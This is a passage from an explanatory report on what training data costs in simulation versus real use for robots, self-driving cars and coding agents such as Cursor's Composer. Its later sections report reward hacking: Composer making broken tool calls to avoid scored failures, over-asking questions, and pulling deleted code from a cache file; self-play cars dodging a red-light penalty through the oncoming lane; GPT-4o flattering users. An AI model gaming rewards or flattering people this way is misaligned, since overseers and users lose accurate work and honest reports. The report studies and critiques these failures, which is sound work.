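At $29 per usable hour, 100,000 years of teleoperated data would cost about $25 billion, somewhat more than the projection cited earlier for OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2026. Finding the workers would be harder than raising the money. With half of each shift usable, the job would take nearly 900,000 operators a full year, and they would need to work in many different homes and workplaces to keep the data from becoming repetitive.

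Advocates of simulation reply that software can easily produce this quantity. If one GPU simulates 1,000 robots at normal speed, a hundred GPUs generate 100,000 robot-years in a year, for about $1.3 million at the A100 rate. Demonstrations with camera images take much more computing. At the speed measured by Fang and colleagues, one GPU produces them about as fast as five teleoperated robots, so 100,000 robot-years would cost around $260 million. Aljalbout and colleagues add that simulation is safer and makes experiments repeatable. Some of them work at NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run these simulators.

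Goldberg's objection is about the quality of simulated data, which can look convincing and still be physically wrong. The recent results weaken that objection for rigid objects on tables, where simulated demonstrations have matched or beaten modest amounts of real data. They provide little evidence about cooking, plumbing or folding laundry. Goldberg also co-authored both *Real2Render2Real* and *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, so the disagreement is mainly over how soon simulation will be good enough for such work.

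### Robots that collect data while they work

Goldberg proposes to close the gap with robots that earn money while they gather data. Conventional engineering, such as explicit motion planning and geometric calculation, would make a robot reliable enough to sell for one narrow job. The data these robots record as they work would then help improve them and teach them related jobs.

Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, sells machines that sort parcels. Over four years they handled more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of data. Teleoperating robots for that long would cost about $2.7 million at $14 an hour, but Ambi's customers were already paying for the machines' work, so the data added little cost beyond recording and storage. That brings the live cost c in the break-even formula close to zero, and a simulator can then pay for itself only by providing practice that the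 working robots don't get.

The drawback is that parcel-sorting robots mostly learn about parcels. Even if their data were more varied, closing the gap at Ambi's average of 5.5 years of data per year would take about 18,000 years. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock could do it in one year, but companies won't buy that many until the robots are useful. Some early demand comes from customers who buy robots to collect data. They accounted for 45% of Leju's revenue from Kuavo robots in 2025, or about 80 million yuan ($11 million), according to the newsletter's figures.

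Other companies began with far less data or gathered it differently. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, said in February 2025 that it had trained its Helix model on about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour. At $29 per usable hour, recording that much in China would cost under $15,000, so Figure probably spent much more on engineers and computing than on the recordings.

Some robots now learn from their own attempts during real work. Shi and colleagues mention a model that the company Physical Intelligence presented in November 2025. Robots using the model made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes while experts stepped in to correct mistakes. The company then retrained the model on the successes, failures and corrections, which more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs. The learning happened in batches between periods of work, so the company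 could test each new version before putting it on a robot.

This was still unusual in late 2025. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* reported that most humanoids were learning from teleoperators or in simulators. It also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who advised staying at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A humanoid that learns in a kitchen has to work within reach of the people who live there, whereas a parcel sorter can practise behind a barrier, where a mistake damages a parcel.

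## What does a self-driving car's experience cost in simulation and on the road?

A self-driving car can practise for a million kilometres in a simple simulator for about $5 of computing. On real roads, a safety driver who earns $30 an hour and averages 25 miles an hour would cost about $750,000 in wages over the same distance. Developers still drive hundreds of millions of real miles, because simulators leave a lot out and because riders and car owners now help pay for the driving.

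### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are at least that safe.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. A fleet then has a probability of (1 − F)^n of driving n miles without a death. A short clean record proves little, because a dangerous fleet could easily achieve it by luck. For 95% confidence, the record must be so long that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

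(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F = 1.09 / 100,000,000, this gives n ≈ 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If one death occurs during testing, the distance needed to show that the cars' death rate is below the human rate rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is below the human rate.

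These figures are for proving that a car is safe, not for training it. A car can learn from a near miss or a clumsy turn, so its developer may have a very safe car long before having enough mileage to prove that it is safe.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven about as far as the RAND figure. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. By Waymo's count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. That mileage is more than enough for comparing injuries but still limited for comparing deaths alone. Waymo's record does include deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died.

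Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another problem with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, one unchanged version would need more than 16 months to cover 275 million miles. A company that updates its software more often than that needs simulation to check each version.

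### What each kind of simulator leaves out

The simplest driving simulator replays a recorded drive. A developer takes the log of a real trip, including the movements of nearby cars and pedestrians, and runs new software in place of the original driver. The computing is cheap, but someone first has to collect and label the recordings, which *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as costly when it involves millions of frames.

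Recorded traffic doesn't react to the simulated car. If the original car drove straight through a junction and the new software waits, the recorded car behind may pass through it. The cameras also recorded the street from only one path. Software can reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, but the images degrade when the simulated car strays too far from that path. Replays are therefore good for checking whether a car recognises a pedestrian, but poor at showing what happens after it drives differently from the original car.

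A traffic simulator without images solves the first problem. It represents lanes as lines and vehicles as boxes that can respond to each other. The driving software receives positions and speeds directly, which makes the simulation extremely fast. But *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any on-board sensors could supply this information. Such a simulator can't show whether a car will detect a cyclist against a low sun.

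The third kind generates the data the car's sensors would record, including camera images and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A developer can then test the whole system, from detecting a cyclist to steering around one. It is slow because the computer has to produce every image and the car's large vision model has to process it.

Developers publish little about the price of generated sensor data. If we guess that one GPU costing $4 an hour can generate it in real time, the data costs 16 cents a mile at 25 miles an hour.

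| Kind of simulation | Computing per million km | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed drives | small, but recording and labelling cost extra | how others react when the car drives differently |
| Traffic without images | about $5 | whether the car recognises what is around it |
| Generated camera and lidar data | about $100,000, on the guess above | whether invented scenes behave like real ones |

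One compromise, used in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), is a simulator that draws a simplified view from the driver's position. The software can learn from pixels at high speed, but the drawings leave out much of what makes real images hard to interpret.

### A billion miles in ten days

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a driving agent trained in GigaFlow, a traffic simulator without images. The agent learned through self-play, practising against copies of itself. One neural network controlled every moving car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and learned from all their experience at once.

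To stop the copies from all driving alike, the team randomly varied each one's rewards and penalties for things like reaching its destination, hitting something or running a red light. Some became cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Each copy knew only its own settings, so it had to cope with neighbours it couldn't predict. The training also discarded up to 80% of the experience, mostly routine driving from which the copies had little left to learn.

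A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about a billion miles, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. That is more than three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars have travelled in total. The computing cost under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the run, excluding the cost of building the simulator and running earlier experiments.

The team then tested the driver on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, and it beat the previous best system on each. In 44,097 Waymax scenes, which come from recorded Waymo drives, the driver had 187 collisions, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because a benchmark car swerved into it or because the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

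GigaFlow's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's maps, so the CARLA result was less independent than it sounds. The nuPlan and Waymax maps came from real cities that the driver had never seen.

In a longer simulation, the driving software averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison favours the software because all the surrounding traffic was copies of it set to drive safely, and none of them had to recognise anything in a camera image. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they haven't shown that the software works on a real road.

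Real traffic also depends on shared habits, and copies of a car trained together in self-play can settle on a way of taking turns at a junction that no human would expect. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues address it by adding a little human driving data to the training (*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, 2026). Self-play may not be essential. In *DriveZero* (2026), it gave no consistent advantage over training one car among other simulated traffic, even though the self-play versions received twice as many training updates.

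Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach at the University of Tartu in Estonia and hope to put the result in a real car. They trained each of their two models for eight to ten days on a single GPU, which would cost at most $1,200 at $5 an hour. On the main CARLA test, the models scored 30 and 29 out of 100, against GigaFlow's 93. They were about a tenth of GigaFlow's size and trained for 630 and 57 simulated years, compared with its 9,500. They also trained on a map of Tartu instead of CARLA's maps.

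Some of the failures came from the scoring rules. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own side of the road, so some cars learned to drive round it in the oncoming lane. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected were reward hacking of this kind. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA counted violations differently. Collisions with other vehicles, by contrast, were about as rare for the better of the two models as for GigaFlow.

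### Testing only the dangerous moments

Most driving is uneventful, so even a fast simulator spends nearly all its time on situations that reveal nothing about crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues made the surrounding traffic more dangerous, then corrected their results for the added danger.

In their simulator, most cars drive normally, but a neural network learns when one of them should cut in or brake in a way that might cause a crash. The crash rate in this traffic is much too high, so the researchers weight each crash by how likely its circumstances would be in ordinary traffic:

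estimated crash rate = (1/n) · Σ crash_i · P_i / Q_i

Here n is the number of tests, and crash_i is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P_i is the probability of that test's traffic movements in normal driving, and Q_i is their probability in the altered simulator. If the simulator makes a particular cut-in 1,000 times as common as it is in normal driving, a crash that follows it counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

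The actions of the network that controlled the traffic also very rarely led to a crash, so Feng and colleagues trained it only on the critical moments. In one experiment, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps. When they kept all the data, the network learned nothing useful.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, ordinary testing needed 190 million trips of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The new method needed about 91,000 trips, roughly 2,100 times fewer. This cut the simulated distance from 76 million kilometres to about 36,000.

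The team also tried the method with a real car on two closed tracks in Michigan, feeding simulated traffic into the car's view of the road. It reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have needed an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many. Because the traffic was simulated, the car could brake and swerve with nobody in its way.

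The corrected crash rate is only as accurate as the model of normal traffic behind it. Feng and colleagues varied road layouts and the behavior of other vehicles, but not the weather or objects on the road. Weighting the results can't show how a car would handle something the simulator leaves out, such as a falling mattress. The study also covers only testing. Its near misses could be useful for training, but the researchers left that for later work.

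### Waymo's generated roads

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator like those for web agents, but one that generates camera images and lidar readings instead of text. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose simulator from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, or an elephant in the road.

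Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road, or add other drivers. They can also return to a recorded drive and have the car go ahead where it originally gave way, and the simulator generates the new view. Ordinary dashcam footage works as a starting point too. Simulating lidar is harder because Genie 3 learned from flat video, so Waymo trained it further to produce matching three-dimensional readings. Waymo could have avoided that work with a camera-only car, but its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras aren't enough.

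At the launch, Waymo said it had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and billions in simulation, or at least ten simulated miles for every real one. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported in late October that the real-road total had since passed 300 million.

Waymo doesn't say in the announcement how many of the simulated miles included generated sensor data, or what they cost. Long scenes require enough computation that Waymo developed a more efficient version of the model for them. The generated elephant looks convincing, but nobody has compared its movements with those of a real elephant in traffic, and Waymo doesn't report how well driving in generated scenes predicts driving in real ones.

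Waymo's trouble in 2026 came from much more ordinary situations. In November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. By then Waymo had been driving on freeways for years, in addition to running simulations.

### Who pays for a real mile?

The developer pays all the costs of a test fleet. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier, one safety driver costs $1.20 a mile, not counting the car, fuel and insurance. Driving RAND's 275 million miles this way would cost $330 million in wages.

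A robotaxi earns fares and needs no paid safety driver, but the fares don't yet cover the costs. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, earning about 15 cents for every dollar it spent. These figures can't be used to calculate a cost per mile, because the division includes other businesses and its spending covers more than daily operations. Investors make up the difference. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

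Many robotaxi miles earn nothing. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the same quarter, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard. An empty car can record the road as well as a full one, but it still uses staff time. Waymo's remote team helped its cars 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles.

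Tesla's customers pay for most of the driving its software does. They buy, charge and insure the car and pay for the driving software, and they have to watch the road and take over when necessary. By late 2025 they had driven more than six billion miles with the software switched on. Hiring safety drivers for that distance at $1.20 a mile would have cost over $7 billion. Tesla's extra cost is mainly sending, storing and processing the recordings it wants.

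Miles driven under an owner's supervision are less informative than driverless ones. When an owner grabs the wheel, the recording shows that the owner objected to the car's driving, but not whether the car would have crashed. Owners also aren't trained test drivers, and if their attention wanders, they put other people on the road at risk too.

Tesla's own robotaxi service is much smaller. In December 2026, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reported that the service had passed 10 million miles and noted that Tesla hadn't made clear whether the total included miles with a human supervisor.

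### Recording on the road, learning elsewhere

A self-driving fleet usually gathers data in traffic while its model's weights stay fixed. Engineers then retrain the model on the recordings in a data centre, test the new version in simulation and on the road, and send it to the cars.

Training on a car's recordings is still live training if the software was driving, but it happens in batches and without experiments. If a person was driving, the model only learns from live data. The truck software company PlusAI (2026), for example, combines more than seven million miles of recorded expert driving with self-play in simulation. It argues that a truck that learns from human driving will only drive as well as a human, and that dangerous situations are too rare on the road to provide enough practice.

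GigaFlow's training history shows why trial and error in traffic would be unacceptable. Early in training, its cars drove out of their lanes and crashed. After about three million kilometres, they still couldn't reliably merge when several lanes narrowed to one. They mastered many of the harder skills only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometres. At RAND's speed of 25 miles an hour, a hundred real cars would need about two and a half years of continuous driving to reach even 90 million kilometres, and they would crash often during that time.

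A real car can learn by trial and error on a small scale. In 2018, researchers at the British company Wayve trained a car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road in less than half an hour of driving. Its reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. The task was simple, there was no traffic, and the safety driver ended each attempt before it became dangerous.

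### What the Uber and Cruise crashes cost

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

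Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months and closed its Arizona operation, which employed around 300 people. It settled with Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors didn't charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In December 2020, Uber announced that it would hand its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora and invest $400 million in Aurora. The crash was probably only one reason for the deal, since the unit had been losing a lot of money.

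In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had hit the woman first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) as it tried to pull over.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide, recalled the software in 950 vehicles and cut about 900 jobs, and its chief executive resigned.

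| Payment by Cruise | Amount |
|---|---|
| Penalty from the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| Criminal fine for a false report to that regulator | $500,000 |
| Penalty from California's utilities commission for withholding information | $112,500 |
| Settlement with the pedestrian, according to press reports | $8–12 million |

The three penalties total $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for the injury. A safety driver would probably have known not to pull over. Cruise had driven about five million miles without safety drivers by the time of the crash, and employing them for those miles would have cost about $6 million in wages, at $1.20 a mile. The penalties and settlement came to $10–14 million, which is more than Cruise had saved on wages.

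The lost business mattered far more. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so only part of that loss can be due to the crash.

### Permits and crash reports in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for public use. Companies must also show that they can pay $5 million in damages. To carry passengers and charge fares, a robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

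Under the DMV's testing rules, companies have ten days to report any collision that damages property or hurts someone. They have also had to report each year how often the self-driving system disengaged and a person took over. In the 2021 reports, the leading cars disengaged about once every 50,000 miles. Feng and colleagues note that critics consider the measure biased, since a company can lower its rate by driving on easier roads.

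The utilities commission collects quarterly figures and counts any contact as a collision, however minor. According to Hubbard's article, Waymo had 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring companies to complete 50,000 test miles at each stage before moving to the next. By the RAND formula, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a system's rate of reported crashes is less than about 30 times the human rate. That requirement can keep very poor systems off the road, but it is far too low to prove that a system is safe.

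In 2026, the rules became stricter and covered more vehicles. New DMV regulations opened the permit system to heavy trucks, and Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits in August. The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the regulations repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) describes a law that now lets police cite the company behind a driverless car for a traffic violation. From 2028, companies will face fines of up to $10,000 if their cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*).

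The DMV's strongest power is to restrict a permit, and it can do so before anyone is hurt. On 11 November 2026 it declared Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from California freeways, although Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It was the second restriction of the year, after similar incidents in May. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities and is again paying specialists to sit behind the wheel while it tests on freeways. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

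## When does learning from live use pay for itself?

Live practice costs a developer very little when customers already pay for the work. Tesla owners, buyers of parcel-sorting robots and users of some coding assistants all fund practice this way. But it stays cheap only if the agent is good enough that people keep using it.

Suppose a subscription to a coding assistant brings in $240 a year (the figures here are invented). The subscription already covers the computing for each reply, so the extra live cost c is mainly the risk that a trial version drives the customer away. If one rollout in 100,000 loses a subscription, c is $0.0024. That is less than k·s, which is $0.03 at the prices in the earlier break-even example, so a simulator would never pay for itself. But a half-trained agent might lose a customer in one of every 100 rollouts. Then c would be $2.40, and a $20,000 simulator would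 pay for itself after about 8,400 rollouts. The cheapest plan is to start in simulation and switch to live use once the agent is competent.

### A new version every five hours

The best-documented example is Composer, the coding agent in the Cursor code editor. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains the agent on its customers' reactions:

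1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and the editor records what users do with its work.
2. Software collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
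5. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep the training "on-policy". This means the rewards are for the behaviour of the model being trained, not an older version. With older data, the training could keep reinforcing a behaviour after it had stopped helping.

Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say they need large batches to make progress. One likely reason is that a customer makes each request only once, so the developer can't compare a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones, and receives equal numbers of each. The scores have a variance of 0.09 if the developer can compare each attempt with others at the same request, but 0.25 if the developer can only compare them with the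 overall average of 50%. In the second case, the developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many rollouts to get an equally clear signal, which is affordable when rollouts are nearly free.

### Small gains at a low price

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
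| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These changes are probably relative to the old rates, which would make them small. If 80% of edits survived before, 81.8% would survive now, or one more edit in every 55. If 10% of replies drew a complaint before, 9.7% would now, or one fewer complaint in about 320 replies. A 30-second wait would become 27 seconds, which users are more likely to notice. Cursor gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also probably resemble the rewards used in training, so they are weaker evidence of quality than an independent test would be.

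Most of Composer's progress seems to come from sources other than live training. Cursor built Composer 2 from an open model, using further training on code and then reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. It scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). That 17-point gain is much larger than any gain in the A/B test, although a benchmark score and a survival rate for edits aren't directly comparable. Live training is still attractive because Cursor can repeat it several times a day at little extra cost.

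### Why a user is harder to simulate than a computer

Jackson and colleagues give this reason for training on real users: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." A developer can copy a computer almost exactly by running the same software in a container, but nobody can copy a programmer who knows what the code is for, leaves much of that out of the request and changes the plan after seeing the first attempt.

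CursorBench gives some idea of how much people leave out of their requests. Its median request is 390 characters long, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks Cursor examined. Yet a typical reference solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two of those benchmarks. In one task, the user reports a confusing error message, points to some code and logs, and asks for a fix. The cause is a fault in a separate tool that translates the code. A simulated user would have to write equally vague requests and then judge the result by wishes left out of the request.

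Developers can have another language model play the user, as Tan and colleagues did with their office assistants. Jackson and colleagues call such research promising but point out that a model of the user introduces its own errors. For example, an agent trained with an overly patient simulated user could learn to ask too many questions.

Copying the computer also takes effort. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the copy has to be as close as possible, because the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment.

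Cursor nevertheless does most of its reinforcement learning in simulation. For Composer 2, it ran each practice session in a separate virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer, and could manage hundreds of thousands of them in one cluster. The machines reach the internet only through a filter that limits their effect on outside systems, and the agent uses a duplicate of Cursor's own servers. This set-up allows several attempts at each task and lets Cursor choose harder tasks as the model improves, neither of which is possible when the tasks come from customers. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next version. In one kind, the agent has to rebuild a feature that was removed from a working program.

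Live use also supplies data for this offline work. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.5 partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which include developers' sessions with agents.

### Broken tool calls and endless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

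Suppose, using invented scores for illustration, that a good result earns +1, a bad one −1, and a discarded attempt 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call, which is discarded, therefore scores higher than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second case was harder to spot because clarifying questions are often useful. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, and the agent received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward never gave it a reason to stop asking. Without a change, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

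Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, they say, while real users who need working code will object, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report.

Their examples only partly support this. Monitoring caught the excessive questions, and they don't say that a user complaint exposed either hack. Monitoring also works in simulation. While training Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, Cursor found that the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and reconstructed another company's programming interface by decompiling its code. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find both tricks without any users involved.

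The argument also depends, as Jackson and colleagues say, on a reward that "truly captures what users want". Users will notice a program that crashes, but they may keep code with a security hole for years, and a reward based on surviving edits would count that code as good the whole time.

### When users reward the wrong thing

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clear counterexample, because users liked its fault, which was sycophancy. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

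OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A simple mixture illustrates how that can happen. Let M be the main reward, U the users' rating and w the weight on U:

R = (1 − w)·M + w·U.

Suppose an honest answer has M = 1.0 and U = 0.6, while a flattering one has M = 0.7 and U = 1.0. Training favours the honest answer if w is below about 0.43 and the flattering one if w is higher. Ratings can therefore be useful at a low weight but harmful at a higher one. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and it also suspects that the changes to memory and training data contributed.

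OpenAI's safeguards resembled Cursor's. It ran its standard tests, and the results looked good, but the tests didn't measure sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving and began withdrawing it on Monday. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

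Live use exposed the problem within days, which partly supports the Cursor team's claim. But users' ratings had helped cause the problem, and the update had passed its A/B test. OpenAI trained this update as a single batch, whereas a five-hour loop could have produced about nine more checkpoints over that weekend, each trained on users' reactions to the previous one.

Cursor's main signal is whether an edit stays in the code. This is better than a thumbs-up because it depends on what programmers do and not only on how they felt about the reply. The signal gets weaker if programmers stop reading the code, because edits that nobody checks also stay in.

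### Which products can learn this way?

Developers can learn from small differences only if their product has many users. To reliably detect a fall in the complaint rate from 10% to 9.7%, a developer needs roughly 150,000 replies from each version. An assistant that answers 1,000 requests a day would take 300 days to collect both sets. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026).

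Feedback must also arrive quickly. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion from Cursor's Tab almost at once, and Cursor can collect data and release a new version every 1.5 to two hours. Training this way cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. If both figures are relative changes, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

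Mistakes must also do little harm or be easy to undo. Programmers can usually reverse a bad edit with version control, and can ignore a bad suggestion. A sent email, a payment or a deleted database is harder to undo. Coding agents also run commands on their users' machines, so Composer's live practice isn't fully contained, even though a person oversees it.

The method also works outside language models. In 2021 Lyft introduced a system that learns from the results of matching drivers with riders. A poor match can't be undone, but it usually wastes only a few minutes. Behdin and colleagues report that the system brought in over $30 million a year in additional revenue. Lyft tested it by alternating between the old and new methods. An ordinary A/B test would have been misleading, because a driver sent to one rider is no longer available to another.

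Long tasks weaken most of these advantages. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before the user looks at anything. If a task takes 12 hours and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours, it will have released at least two newer versions before the reward arrives. Cursor would then have to train on data from older versions or release checkpoints less often.

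Longer tasks also provide fewer rewards for the same amount of work. A single reward may cover hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one faulty tool call among hundreds barely affects it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint where the model made a mistake, then trained the model to behave as though it had seen the hint. This helps only if something other than the user's final reaction identifies the mistake.

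However, a judgment of a finished job can be clearer than a reaction to a single edit, and Jackson and colleagues hope to use that. For now, Cursor still relies on chosen problems for its work on long tasks, and it weighted Grok 4.7's reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours.

### Should a deployed agent ever stop learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that agents often shouldn't learn from live use. Their argument is narrower than the one in David Silver and Richard Sutton's essay on learning from experience. It covers "measurable deployment", where the agent has too little capacity and time to reach the best possible behaviour but still receives a reward signal after release.

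In such settings, they say, what the agent has learned keeps going out of date. The agent's own actions change the world, as when recommendations change people's tastes. Conditions and goals also shift, and new situations keep appearing. In their small simulated test, a fixed controller for a pendulum failed as the joint rusted, while one that kept learning continued to work. They accept that some agents can stop learning, such as a program that has completely solved draughts.

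Periodic retraining is the obvious alternative. Behdin and colleagues concede that it can count as continual learning, but object that it usually leaves the timing and direction of updates to people, which can be an advantage for safety. They answer the safety objection by arguing that a frozen agent also becomes unsafe as the world changes. This is a good reason to update an agent, but not to let it update without testing between updates. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, so its loop is a very fast form of periodic retraining.

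They also limit their position to signals that developers can trust, and they include click-through rates among these. The GPT-4o case suggests that a signal can be plentiful and accurately recorded and still reward the wrong behavior.

A smaller product might manage with much less data. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that improves an agent from single live attempts, without resets. The system stores recent attempts and reuses each one in many updates to a small set of added weights while the agent keeps working.

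They tested it on 100 scenarios in which an attacker, played by another model, tried to make an 8-billion-parameter agent break its instructions. The agent resisted 27.2% of the time before training and 75.2% after training with the best method, measured across all the scenarios, including those it had practised on. On scenarios it hadn't yet met, it averaged 61.2% during training, while an agent that only received earlier examples in its prompt averaged 28.3%.

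A hundred scenarios is very few compared with Cursor's traffic, but an automatic checker supplied the rewards, and real customers give much less consistent feedback. Reusing old attempts also has a limit. With one of the other training methods, results improved as Fallah and colleagues kept attempts for longer, up to 25 updates, but became unstable at 50.

### What users agree to

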